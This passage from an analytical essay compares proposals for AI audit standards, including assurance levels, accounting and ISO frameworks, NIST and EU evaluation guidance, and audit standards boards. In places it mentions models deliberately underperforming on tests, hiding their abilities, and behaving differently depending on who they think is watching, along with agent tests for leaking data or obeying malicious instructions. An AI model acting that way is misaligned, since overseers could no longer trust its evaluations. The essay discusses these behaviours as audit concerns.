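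Auditors would choose their own methods, including which metrics to use, how to draw out a model's abilities and what counts as success or failure. They could also widen the scope if they found something unexpected. The paper suggests that they register their questions, metrics and criteria for success before testing begins, to stop them from adjusting the method to suit the result.

A standard should leave methods open for two reasons. Companies optimise for whatever a fixed test measures, so the test gradually stops measuring safety. Standards bodies also usually take years to revise a text, while AI capabilities can change within months. For example, a standard that fixed the token budget for cyber tests at 10 million would have missed the large gains that the UK AI Security Institute found at 100 million.

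The same freedom makes results less comparable than promised. If two AAL-2 auditors disagreed about a model because they had used different harnesses, the insurer would know that both had seen the same kinds of records, but not which had tested the model better. Brundage and colleagues seem to recognise this, because they list standardising methods among the things needed to make AAL-2 feasible.

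They also expect specialists to do much of the work. Their proposed accreditation programme would have a basic tier for all auditors and endorsements in fields such as capability evaluation, information security and biosecurity. A lead auditor could hire a biosecurity laboratory and a team of hackers, but would remain responsible for the scope, the conclusions and the report. Few organisations could supply all the expertise an audit needs on their own. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role.

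The paper doesn't rule out detailed procedures for particular kinds of test. It calls for a standard with general goals and flexible practices closely tailored to what AI systems can do. Its proposal differs from a layered standard mainly in how much it would bind auditors to particular methods.

### Who would audit the auditors

In an article on the White House accord, Desai asks who audits the AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Congress created that board after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The proposed body would write standards for auditors, subject to government approval. It would also accredit auditors, inspect their work, impose fines and withdraw credentials.

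The body would be private so that it could change its rules quickly and pay enough to compete with the AI industry for staff. The paper suggests that several governments appoint board members, many of them from outside both AI and auditing, so that no one government or industry controls the body. Until such a body exists, AI companies, insurers and philanthropists could pay watchdogs to publish regular reviews of audit quality.

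The need to inspect audits is perhaps the best practical argument for a unified standard. An inspector who wants to know whether an AAL-2 audit deserved its rating needs a written account of what AAL-2 requires, and can't compare auditors who each define the level differently. The most direct inspection would give a second auditor the same access and see whether they reach the same conclusion. Repeating even an AAL-1 audit in full might cost as much as the original, so inspectors would probably repeat only parts of it. They would also need to know what a competent biosecurity trial or attack on a filter looks like, which a general process does not specify.

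Brundage has a stake in this debate. He directs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier AI companies, and several of his co-authors work for organisations that might carry out such audits. The paper states that not all of its authors endorse every claim.

### Two other single frameworks

The engineering association IEEE is drafting P8000.1, a standard for scoring the trustworthiness of all kinds of AI systems. It grew out of a specification that merged three existing frameworks. IEEE (2024) presented the merged specification as a solution to fragmentation that grades systems on six principles instead of simply passing or failing them. The working group approved a first draft in April 2026, but IEEE's *Standard for a Method and Criteria to Assess the Trustworthiness* still lists P8000.1 as an active project, not a published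 standard.

P8000.1 now has seven principles, including technical robustness and safety, transparency, privacy, and accountability. A system gets a separate score for each, so good privacy protection can't hide poor safety as it could in a single grade. But the invented company's capability tests, attacks on its filters and trial with novices would presumably all count towards the score for robustness and safety. An insurer who cares about pathogens would still see one number where several would be more useful.

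The draft also lets assessors select criteria that suit regional norms, laws and values. That makes sense for fairness or privacy, where the rules differ between countries, but two systems with the same score may then have met different criteria. The insurer would also want to know both the score and the AAL, because the score rates the system and the AAL rates the basis for the auditor's confidence.

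*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents another common framework, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. Assessors interview everyone from a company's leaders to the people its system affects, and collect data, code and other records. They then grade the system from "lagging" to "industry-leading" on 41 topics, such as experimental design and monitoring. Each topic gets one grade for the company's process and another for the results.

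The assessors use these grades to rate each of five stages of development and the system as a whole. A 1 means they did not have enough access. A 2 means the system falls short of basic expectations, a 3 means it meets them, and a 4 means it follows best practice. The overall rating is the lowest stage rating.

This rule stops a company from offsetting weak testing with excellent documentation. It also mixes two things on one scale, because a 1 describes the assessors' access while the other ratings describe the system. A reader who sees a 1 beside a 2 could easily think the first system is worse, when the assessors may not have seen enough of it. Ratings of 1 would also be common, because a single topic that the assessors cannot rate for lack of access makes the overall rating a 1. If they had a 98% chance of adequate access on each of the 41 topics, independently, they would still give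 a 1 about 56% of the time (1 − 0.98⁴¹ ≈ 0.56).

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems, a tool that tagged business documents for a private firm and one that helped a public agency allocate housing. Through interviews, they found that the firm had built its tool partly because its leaders wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, and that it had not properly consulted the tool's intended users. At the housing agency, one user had no way to find out how the tool affected the people it was meant to help.

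They also interviewed six experts, who mostly found the framework comprehensive and easy to learn. One praised it for giving organisations a shared idea of "what good looks like". But another repeatedly called it too high-level, and a third thought it less applicable to general-purpose AI, which includes frontier models. Three suggested that a process designed for a specific field would make companies more willing to take part.

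The evidence is thin, as the researchers acknowledge. They found the experts through their own contacts, and the firm had already retired the tagging tool. They did not collect evidence about results in either pilot, such as the data used or the model's performance, so they tested the interviews much more than the grading. The pilots suggest that one set of questions can uncover bad management in very different organisations, but they offer no evidence that one set of grades can tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

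### Whether one level can describe an uneven audit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to conduct each audit at a specific level. Suppose the invented company's auditor has repeated the company's capability tests and inspected the model's internals. The auditor then has excellent evidence about what the model can do, but much weaker evidence for the company's judgement that the model is safe to release, because that judgement depends on whether a harmless stand-in task predicts what would happen with a real pathogen.

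Suppose the auditor is 95% confident that the company ran and reported its trial properly, 90% confident that the model did not deliberately underperform, and 60% confident that the result would carry over to the dangerous task. The auditor can conclude from the trial that the model gives novices no meaningful help with that task only if all three are true. The average of these figures is about 82%, but the chance that all three hold can't be higher than 60%, and is about 51% if they are independent. A level based on the average would mislead the insurer. A level based on the lowest figure would be safer, but would hide how good the capability evidence is.

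A further problem is that the AALs mainly measure how hard it would be for the company to mislead the auditor, while the stand-in task would be in doubt even if the company were honest. An AAL-3 auditor could read every document and monitor the company for years and still not know whether success with a harmless organism predicts success with a dangerous one.

The same is true of some doubts about the models. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found that models behave somewhat differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer reveal this in their written reasoning and that the field does not really know how to solve the problem. More access might help researchers study it, but moving up a level doesn't give an auditor a solution. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in alignment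 techniques among the uncertainties that remain at AAL-3, but they also say that a conclusion at that level is highly likely to be true. That can only be right if the auditor keeps the conclusion narrow.

The best reply is that auditors can do that. Most of the paper's example conclusions are narrow. One covers whether the auditor reproduced some tests, and another covers whether the company hid any large training runs. The invented company's auditor could say at AAL-2 that the company ran the trial as described, and express reservations about what the trial implies for pathogens. The paper asks auditors to state the scope of their work, anything they excluded, their reasoning and any reservations.

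Supporters of a unified standard could go further and have auditors give a level for each conclusion as well as an overall level, much as Kim and colleagues report a rating for each stage beside the overall one. The overall level would be no higher than the lowest level among the conclusions it depends on. This seems better than giving only a single level. Because every level would use the same scale, the insurer could still compare companies, and would also see when one had strong evidence about capabilities but weak evidence about deployment risk.

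Many readers would still look only at the headline, and the invented company would have a strong incentive to advertise its highest level. Outsiders would mostly see a short public summary, so the reservations would help them only if the auditor included those reservations in the summary. Auditors would also need to know what each level requires for each kind of evidence. For example, Brundage and colleagues have AAL-2 auditors reproduce a sample of the company's own tests, but do not say what auditors should do instead for a large human trial. They describe their levels as preliminary sketches and leave more rigorous specification to later work.

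## The case for general principles with specialised procedures

A layered standard would put the missing detail into separate texts. A general text would cover independence, competence, evidence and the wording of conclusions, and each kind of evaluation would have its own specialised text. Auditors would have to follow the general text and every specialised text that applied to the claim they were auditing.

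Some rules hold for every test and others don't. If the statistician who checks the invented company's trial owns shares in the company, users should discount her opinion. The same goes for a hacker who tests the filters, so one rule on conflicts of interest can cover both people. It is much harder to write one rule on how much evidence is enough, because a rule general enough to cover both tests would give neither tester much help. The number of participants matters a great deal in the trial with novices. When testing the filters, the number of attempts matters less than who makes them, since ten thousand crude requests could all fail where one expert would succeed in an afternoon.

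The rules also go out of date at different rates. An auditor in 2036 will still need to be independent of the company, but a token budget that was large enough to show a model's best performance in 2025 may be far too small for a model released a year later. If one standard contained both kinds of rule, its publisher would have to keep reopening the whole text for revision or let the methods become outdated.

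Most of the evidence for combining general principles with specialised procedures comes from fields that already do so. No single paper defines this position the way Brown and Brundage and colleagues define theirs.

### From greenhouse gases to sustainability

Accountants have had a general standard, ISAE 3000, for years. In 2012 its publisher, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), added ISAE 3410 for audits of greenhouse gas statements, in which companies report their emissions. An auditor of such a statement follows both standards, and ISAE 3410 supplies the rules specific to emissions. For example, the auditor must decide whether to visit the company's main facilities, and the audit report must warn readers that emissions figures are inherently uncertain because the underlying science is incomplete. A similar standard for human uplift trials might require every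 auditor to warn readers that the novices in the trial worked on a harmless stand-in.

In 2024 the IAASB issued ISSA 5000, which covers all sustainability information, from emissions to working conditions. ISAE 3410 supplemented ISAE 3000, but ISSA 5000 replaces ISAE 3000 for sustainability. According to the *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (IAASB, 2025), auditors who use it need no other standards except those on ethics and quality management. ISSA 5000 applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. The IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) state that ISAE 3410 will be withdrawn at that point and that auditors may no longer use ISAE 3000 for sustainability, though some countries can keep their own versions for a time. ISAE 3000 still applies to other subjects, which would include claims about AI.

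ISSA 5000 gives more detail than ISAE 3000 on matters that are difficult to audit in sustainability reports. Such reports mix numbers with prose, so the auditor sets a threshold for material errors in the numbers but only has to consider what would be material in the prose. The invented company's claim also mixes the two, since it gives the gain in novices' success as a number and states in prose that "its safeguards hold".

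The board also had to decide who could use the standard, because people outside accountancy check sustainability reports too. The IAASB staff's *Basis for Conclusions* (2024) records that some commenters wanted everyone to follow the accountants' own rules on ethics and quality. The board refused because it wanted a standard that every kind of practitioner could use. Other firms may follow different rules if an "appropriate authority", such as a regulator, has judged those rules at least as demanding. The board considered letting firms judge this themselves but decided against it, fearing that they would do so inconsistently. A general standard for AI audits would have to settle the same question for METR or a biosecurity laboratory, and the answer would not depend on which test they ran.

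### The American building blocks

In the United States, the Auditing Standards Board of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) has kept separate layers, which it calls building blocks, for attestation, its term for this kind of work. An auditor always applies at least two of them together, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026).

| Layer | When it applies | Text for a reasonable-assurance audit of sustainability information |
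|---|---|---|
| Common concepts | Every engagement | AT-C 105 |
| Level of service | Depends on the type of engagement and the assurance sought | AT-C 205 |
| Subject matter | Depends on what the claim is about | AT-C 325 (proposed) |

In February 2026 the board proposed revisions to the common concepts and to its sections on reasonable and limited assurance. It also proposed two new sections on sustainability, AT-C 325 for reasonable assurance and AT-C 330 for limited assurance.

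In one of the revisions, the board wants to drop the phrase "review evidence" from its rules on limited assurance, because some auditors may take it to mean a different kind of evidence. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026) explains that the auditor may need less evidence for limited assurance, but the evidence is of the same kind. Supporters of a layered standard would put a rule like this in the general text.

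The rules on risk show how the general and specialised layers work together. For reasonable assurance, the proposed general section requires auditors to look for possible errors at whatever level of detail suits the subject. The sustainability section specifies that level. For example, auditors have to consider separately whether a figure is complete and whether it is accurate. For limited assurance, the general section only requires auditors to identify areas where a material error is likely. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed new sustainability information AT-C sections* (2026) adds that AT-C 330 would also require them to learn how the company's internal controls work. Limited assurance would therefore involve more work for a sustainability report than for many other subjects.

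An AI section could build on the general rules in the same way. Under the proposals, an auditor can't give limited assurance after only asking questions. If the subject is not numerical, analysing figures may not be practicable either, and the auditor then needs another procedure. For the claim "its safeguards hold", an AI section could require somebody competent to attack the safeguards.

Where the board's attestation rules gave no guidance, auditors had been borrowing from standards for other kinds of work. The board revised the rules because it worried that this would lead auditors to treat similar cases differently. There was a similar inconsistency in the Digital Services Act audits, where EY tested YouTube's recommendation settings but only confirmed that Facebook's existed.

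The evidence that layers can change at different speeds is mixed. In January 2026 the IAASB changed ISAE 3000's rules on outside experts but left ISSA 5000 alone, explaining that ISSA 5000 already fitted the new ethics rules and that a new standard in an evolving area needed "a stable platform" (IAASB, 2026). The American layers are more tightly connected. To revise the common rules, the American board also had to propose amendments to six other sections, and a firm that wants to adopt a new sustainability section early must also adopt the other revised sections that apply to the same engagement.

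The AICPA's proposed attestation standards are still drafts. Its *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026) lists 23 responses to a consultation that closed on 30 June. If the board approves the standards, they will take effect in June 2029, more than three years after the first draft. An AI procedure that took as long would be out of date by the time it took effect. Separating general principles from specialised procedures would therefore help AI auditors keep up only if the procedures were written through a faster process.

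### Whether accountants are returning to broad standards

ISSA 5000 looks like a counterexample to the case for layers. ISAE 3410, the standard for greenhouse gases, was the sort of specialised procedure that supporters want for AI. The IAASB withdrew it after about twelve years, once it had approved the broader ISSA 5000 (*IAASB withdraws one standard after approval of broader one*, FM magazine). If accountants no longer think greenhouse gases need their own standard, perhaps attacks on filters don't need one either.

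But ISSA 5000, though broader than ISAE 3410, is much narrower than ISAE 3000, which it replaces for most sustainability work. In 2021, 99% of the world's largest audit firms used ISAE 3000 or a national equivalent, according to FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard*. The profession still decided to write a dedicated standard, which counts against Brown's view that the general one needs only criteria, guidance and training.

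The board dropped ISAE 3410 more because its boundary was unclear than because of its contents. Under the draft of ISSA 5000, auditors would still have used ISAE 3410 whenever they gave a separate conclusion on a greenhouse gas statement. Commenters complained that the same emissions figures could then need different work depending on how the auditor arranged the conclusions. The board agreed that greenhouse gas statements no longer really differed from other information about emissions. It found that ISSA 5000 adequately covered ISAE 3410's requirements and decided that the remaining explanatory material could become guidance. ISAE 3410 also helped to shape ISSA 5000, because the board favoured its approach to assessing risk in limited-assurance work.

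AI standard-setters could make the same mistake. A trial in which novices use the model with its filters on is partly a test of the filters. If one procedure covered trials and another covered safeguards, and they required different work on the same result, auditors would be as confused as they were about emissions. Standard-setters could fix this by drawing a better boundary between the two procedures or by merging them. That would not justify using one procedure for both a quiz about pathogens and a trial with 2,000 people, because an auditor needs different evidence to check each.

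The American proposals are perhaps the best answer to the objection. The Auditing Standards Board based its proposed sustainability sections on ISSA 5000 but wrote them as additions to its general rules, so much of the same content can go into either a stand-alone standard or a supplement to general rules. ISSA 5000 is therefore some evidence about how to organise specialised rules, but only weak evidence that auditors can do without them.

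A weaker reply relies on the board's plans. On its project page, *Sustainability Assurance*, the IAASB says it will probably need a "suite of standards" with more specific rules. But it wrote this while ISSA 5000 was still a proposal, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) does not schedule any such standards. The plan does include a new item on other subject-specific assurance, such as for the digital tagging of company reports, but the board is only gathering information so far. It will also consider whether such subjects are close enough to ordinary corporate reporting to fall within its remit, and a claim about pathogens might not be. The board is therefore unlikely to write specialised procedures for AI companies soon.

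### Laboratories, inspectors and certifiers

Engineers and manufacturers use another layered system, the ISO/IEC 17000 family, which covers organisations that check whether something meets a requirement. ISO/IEC 17000 defines the shared vocabulary. The specialised standards are divided by what the checker does, rather than by subject as the accountants' are. ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17020 to inspectors, ISO/IEC 17021-1 to certifiers of management systems and ISO/IEC 17065 to certifiers of products.

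Laboratories, inspectors and product certifiers all have to be impartial and protect confidential information, and CASCO, the ISO committee responsible for their standards, uses common wording for such rules. Other requirements depend on the type of work. A laboratory has to show that its methods are valid and evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements. A lift inspector relies more on professional judgement. A product certifier must give the final decision to someone who took no part in the evaluation, and any testing behind that decision has to meet the relevant parts of the laboratory standard.

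The invented company's audit could use the same division of labour. The team testing its capabilities would follow laboratory rules, the people inspecting its servers inspection rules, and the organisation signing the conclusion rules for certifiers. A small evaluator such as METR could then specialise in testing without becoming an accountancy firm.

The family of standards has begun to include requirements specific to AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements, such as knowledge of AI, for organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. Those organisations certify how a company manages AI, so the new standard is of little help to someone who has to test a model.

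Even with good general rules for laboratories, AI evaluators would still need a text that explains how to run each test and what its result can support. ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory standard, requires valid methods but leaves the methods themselves to other texts, such as a standard for measuring lead in water. A water laboratory can also test its method on a sample with a known amount of lead. AI evaluators rarely have anything comparable, because nobody can give them a model whose true danger is already known.

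### Four layered proposals for AI

In its *Outline* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposes a high-level standard for testing AI that would define terms, help organisations set objectives, and describe what they need in place before testing. The *Outline* leaves specific methods to an appendix because they are diverse and some are immature. The main text would still require testers to report what they could not measure, how far their results generalise, and why they made particular choices.

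NIST also warns that no test can evaluate some characteristics rigorously enough for high-assurance work. An auditor who accepts this might have to refuse reasonable assurance on part of the hypothetical claim. The outline is mainly for people who test AI, so it would have to be combined with rules for auditors before it could serve as an audit standard.

NIST has meanwhile begun covering particular methods in separate documents. It published a draft on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) later introduced a four-stage method that organisations can adapt to any AI system. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft, with comments open until 22 February. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US administration's term for AI.) Together, these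 documents cover much of what a layered standard would need, although NIST does not present them as one.

In its comments on the outline of NIST's testing standard, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) asks for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI that "extends, rather than displaces" existing standards. It compares a frontier model with a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays. Because the program takes one kind of image and returns one kind of answer, a tester can list in advance what might go wrong, which nobody can do for a model that will answer questions about anything. The Forum also wants the standard to distinguish tests that a developer runs for its own use from tests meant to show conformity, and to follow CASCO's guidance on the latter.

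The Forum recommends basing the appendix on its own technical reports, which would give its members, the companies under evaluation, considerable influence over the rules. Its proposal also separates kinds of AI rather than kinds of test, so a single appendix for frontier models could still treat the quiz, the trial with novices and the attack on the filters alike. The appendix would need further divisions to give each kind of test its own procedures.

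The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June, divides its work differently again, into a "Requirements and Guidance" layer and an "Assessment Enablement" layer. Roughly, the first covers what an organisation should do and the second covers how somebody can check. The specifications will be modular, so that each company is assessed only on the parts relevant to its role. Founding members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the insurer Armilla AI. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says the company hopes Appia will create a technical language that lets institutions in different countries trust each other's work.

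Appia's most distinctive idea is that companies should be able to reuse evidence. Suppose a software firm builds a tool for hospitals on the invented company's model. If the company has already shown that the model conforms to the relevant modules, the software firm can pass that evidence to the hospital and show only that its own part conforms. This could avoid much duplicated testing. But a test of the filters is of little use to the hospital if the software firm has replaced them or connected the model to patient records. NIST's outline notes that components that work well in one setting may behave differently in another. Each module would therefore have to specify which changes invalidate the old evidence, and those changes would differ between a capability test and a safeguard test.

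Companies can already combine two schemes to get something like a layered audit. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant uses the AICPA's general attestation rules to report on a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, adds technical tests repeated at least every quarter. These might include attempts to make an agent leak data or obey malicious instructions. A customer who reads both reports learns about the company's controls and how its product behaves under attack.

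Neither scheme formally incorporates the other, so nobody is required to reconcile a clean SOC 2 report with a bad result in the technical tests. The combination also inherits any weaknesses in SOC 2 work. The Journal of Accountancy's *Attestation* page lists a warning from accountants that the push for fast, high-volume examinations may damage quality and objectivity. AIUC-1 is mainly for businesses that sell or use agents, and its requirements would not cover how the invented company should run a trial with novices.

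| Proposal | General part | Specialised part | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST testing standard | Terms, objectives, governance and documentation | Appendix of methods | Still an outline when NIST updated its project page on 30 July 2026; needs a full draft before it goes to standards bodies |
| Frontier Model Forum's request | Existing ISO/IEC testing standards | Appendix on advanced general-purpose AI | Submitted in September 2025; depends on NIST's next draft |
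| Appia | Requirements and guidance | Criteria and guidelines for assessors | Launched in June 2026, with no publication date announced for its specifications |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Examination of controls | Repeated technical tests of agents | Both in use; comments on updates to accountants' framework for information-system controls close in mid-January |

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has gone furthest in combining general and specific rules on frontier evaluations in one text. In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out how companies can meet their safety and security duties under the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers their chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. The Code is voluntary and sets requirements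 for companies, not auditors, so it is not an audit standard, but auditors could draw criteria from it.

The chapter's most general rule on testing requires every model evaluation to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is sound within the test, whether or not it holds outside it. A result is reproducible if other people can get a consistent answer with the same data, methods and conditions.

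These requirements make sense for every kind of evaluation, but an auditor would check them in different ways. To judge the internal validity of the trial with novices, the auditor would ask whether the laboratory randomly assigned people to groups. For a capability test, the auditor would look for tasks that the model passed by exploiting a loophole. The Code lists human uplift studies and adversarial tests among the methods a company may use, but doesn't give each its own rules.

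Other parts of the appendix on evaluations are more specific. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the part on elicitation as requiring companies to use at least state-of-the-art methods, guard against models that hide their abilities, and match the skills and resources of likely attackers. Another part requires companies testing their safeguards to consider whether they work as planned, whether someone could get around them, and whether they may become less effective over time. Capability tests don't raise these questions in the same form, which supports the idea that safeguards need some rules of their own.

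Even the rules on elicitation leave many choices open. The Future of Life Institute records practices such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in tests on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, counting a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in five attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Two companies could both claim state-of-the-art elicitation while one reported 20% and the other 67%. A specialised procedure could require them to report both figures.

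The Code also requires outside evaluators for most models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes exceptions for models comparably safe to one already assessed and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should have adequate access, which may include a model's internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. That version is ideal for testing capabilities, but it can't show whether the public product's filters work. The Code doesn't specify how much access is adequate for each kind of test, so the evaluator and the company have to negotiate it.

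METR's (2025) sample safety framework follows the Code. It repeats the requirements for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility almost word for word, and adds "appropriate safety margins". A company that copied this into its own policy would commit itself to sensible principles, but an auditor would still not know how many participants a trial needs or how wide the safety margins should be.

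The Code's duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The European Commission could enforce the underlying law from a year later, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who led the drafting asked the EU's AI Office to keep adding guidance as the technology develops. They had expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. With so few companies to consult, the Office could probably update detailed procedures much faster than accountants update theirs.

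The Code also contains an alternative to frequent updates, which is to require "state-of-the-art" elicitation. This requirement becomes stricter as methods improve, without anyone rewriting it, but the auditor has to know what the state of the art is. If evaluators have published good guidance on a method, the auditor can compare the company's work with it. Otherwise, the company and its auditor may decide between themselves what counts as good enough.

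## The case for writing procedures method by method first

Some public bodies are already setting out good testing practice, one kind of test at a time. The main example is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026. It covers tests in which a computer grades the model's answers, often by using another language model.

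These bodies differ from supporters of a layered standard mainly in the order of work, because they are publishing detailed guidance before anyone has settled the general text. They do not reject general principles. NIST is drafting its general testing standard alongside its guides to particular methods, and much of the Network's advice would apply to any kind of test.

The best argument for writing procedures method by method first is that people write better rules about work they have already done. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that its draft guide reflects experience of testing frontier models with leading American AI companies. The Network's more practical reason for starting with automated tests is that new outside evaluators will probably run these first. The UK AI Security Institute, in *International evaluation best practice and open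 questions in AI measurement* (2026), adds that agreement between institutes should make their results easier to compare. None of these sources claims that experts agree more about automated tests than about other kinds, although the Network's members did agree on this text.

Some of the Network's warnings could only have come from practice. One is that two commercial providers may offer the same model with materially different abilities, because one stores the model's weights less precisely or lets it read less text at once. An auditor who tested the invented company's model through the wrong provider could get a falsely reassuring score. Given only a general rule that evidence must be reliable, few auditors would ask who was running the model.

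### From objective to debugging

Suppose an evaluator wants to use a quiz about pathogens to help check the claim that the invented company's model gives novices no meaningful help. Under the Network's guide, the work would go roughly as follows.

1. Objective: the evaluator decides why it is testing before it runs anything. Comparing two models and assessing the risk of misuse may call for different questions, scoring and reports.
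2. Construct: it defines exactly what the test should measure and what it leaves out. "Knowledge of microbiology" would be too vague. "Ability to diagnose a failed laboratory step from a written description" is better, and if the evaluator also cares about proposing a remedy, it should measure that separately.
3. Choice of test: it surveys the public tests, reads some of the questions, and records whether each test measures the construct directly or is merely related to it. It avoids tests on which all the best models score so highly that the results no longer separate them. It also considers whether the model might have seen the questions in training.
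4. Protocol: it settles how to ask the questions and score the answers. The scoring has to be the same for every model. The prompts may differ, because a prompt that suits one model can hide what another is able to do.
5. Elicitation: it tries two to five questions by hand, then tunes its prompts and settings on most of the others, keeping the rest unseen for the final score. It keeps a record of the settings it rejected.
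6. Running and debugging: it starts with small runs, keeps full logs and reads transcripts, especially of failures and odd answers. A low score may be due to formatting errors or a subtle refusal, and a high one to a model that found the answers online.

Most of these steps leave records that someone else can inspect. If the company ran the quiz itself, an auditor could ask for the log of rejected settings and check whether the company had tried 40 prompts and reported the one with the lowest score. Telling auditors to request that log is much more useful than telling them to "obtain sufficient evidence".

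Some of the advice would need changing before an auditor could rely on it. To detect a faulty copy of a model, the Network suggests checking that results on the hand-tried questions are broadly consistent with published scores, including the developer's. But there may be only five such questions. If the fault reduced the model's success rate from 60% to 40%, the model would still answer at least three of the five correctly about 32% of the time. The developer's score may also be what the auditor is meant to check. An auditor who investigated only the results that disagreed with the developer's would tend to find faults whose correction brought the two closer together.

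The Network also does not say which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritise. France's institute has since suggested starting from the decision the test will inform, then running light tests to see whether anything is worth examining in depth. This is sensible planning advice, but an auditor cannot use it to judge whether a company that skipped a step did inadequate work.

### What the guide leaves out

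The Network excludes six kinds of evaluation, and gives a specific reason for only one.

| Kind of evaluation | Reason or reference given |
|---|---|
| Safeguard tests | None; the exclusion applies even to tests that a computer can run, such as checks on refusals |
| Tests of agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks | They raise further questions about reliability, the agent's software and the isolated environment where it runs; refers readers to METR and NIST, among others |
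| Expert assessment of whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level | None |
| Propensity tests | None |
| Human uplift trials | Refers readers to a separate guide |
| Open-world evaluations, an emerging field that tests models on messier, more realistic tasks | Refers readers to a separate paper |

Most of the evidence for the invented claim would therefore fall outside the guide, which covers the quiz but not the attempt to break into a simulated network, the trial with novices or the attack on the filters. The institutes plan to give particular attention to agents in their next guidance. That is a natural next step, since many of the same practices apply to agents, but no guide would yet cover the claim "its safeguards hold".

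The Network also leaves out how to interpret results, which may be a greater problem for auditors. An evaluator could follow every step and produce a sound score of 62% on the quiz, and the auditor would still not know whether 62% supports a claim of "no meaningful help". The guide is for people who run tests, so it did not have to settle what an auditor may conclude from them.

### The American draft behind it

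The Network built on NIST AI 800-2, the January draft on automated benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. NIST took comments on it until the end of March. The draft is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at companies that develop or use AI and at outside evaluators. It covers both language models and agents, and its three parts deal with setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST says benchmarks are a common tool and may be especially useful to organisations short of time, money or expertise, but accepts that they cannot meet every objective.

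NIST asked commenters which of its practices were already established and which were only emerging. An auditor would need to know this too, because it is hard to fault a company for ignoring a practice that the field has not yet accepted. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to address evaluations done for certification and the needs of non-technical readers, since insurers and regulators increasingly use the results. An insurer reading the invented company's audit report would be one of these non-technical readers.

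NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2. The Network's guide refers readers to it for further detail at almost every stage, and so depends on a text that could still change. NIST also uses a different term, "performance optimisation", for what the Network calls elicitation. The difference is small, but it arose between two guides to the same method, one of which builds on the other.

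The pace is also a concern. NIST released its draft on evaluating uplift (SP 2400-801) in November, about ten months after the benchmark draft. If it kept drafting one guide at a time at that pace, it would need until about March 2030 to cover safeguard tests, propensity tests, expert assessment and open-world evaluations. Several teams working in parallel could be much faster, but an auditor hired this month would have to work without most of these guides.

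### A standing board to revise the standards

A body that starts with detailed procedures also has to plan for revising them. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that fixed standards for AI audits do harm because they multiply, contradict each other and soon fall behind the technology.

Manheim and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which in less than a year gained a new underlying model and the ability to read and generate images. They think an audit standard suited to the original product would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023. Early that year, programmers also released AutoGPT, which used several instances of a language model to carry out plans with many steps. No internal audit had tested for this, they say, because people had assumed that models which only produced text could not act as agents. A model can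 also become more dangerous without changing. For instance, if better software for designing biological molecules appears, a model that can write programs may become more useful to a bioterrorist.

Fixed limits on measured risk can also turn into targets, because companies will be tempted to stop just below them when further reductions cost money. The invented company would have little reason to reduce a gain of 4.9 percentage points once its trial had met the five-point limit.

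Manheim and colleagues therefore propose an AI Audit Standards Board, a permanent body that would write auditing methods, keep revising them and advise on new cases. Working groups would deal with particular fields, such as medicine and law enforcement. AI companies would take part alongside auditors, regulators and the public, but would not control the board. The board would issue guidance rather than regulations, though governments could require companies to follow it. Its job would be narrower than that of the oversight body Brundage and colleagues propose, which would also police the auditors.

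The proposal draws on several industries. In American accounting, the Financial Accounting Standards Board routinely issues guidance when new problems arise, and outside auditors get extensive access to a company without publishing its secrets. Aviation and nuclear regulators examine safety culture as well as equipment, such as how employees see their company's commitment to safety. Drug regulators inspect regularly and publish the results. Manheim and colleagues want AI auditors to similarly examine the whole development process, because some faults, such as maliciously altered training data, may not be visible in the finished model.

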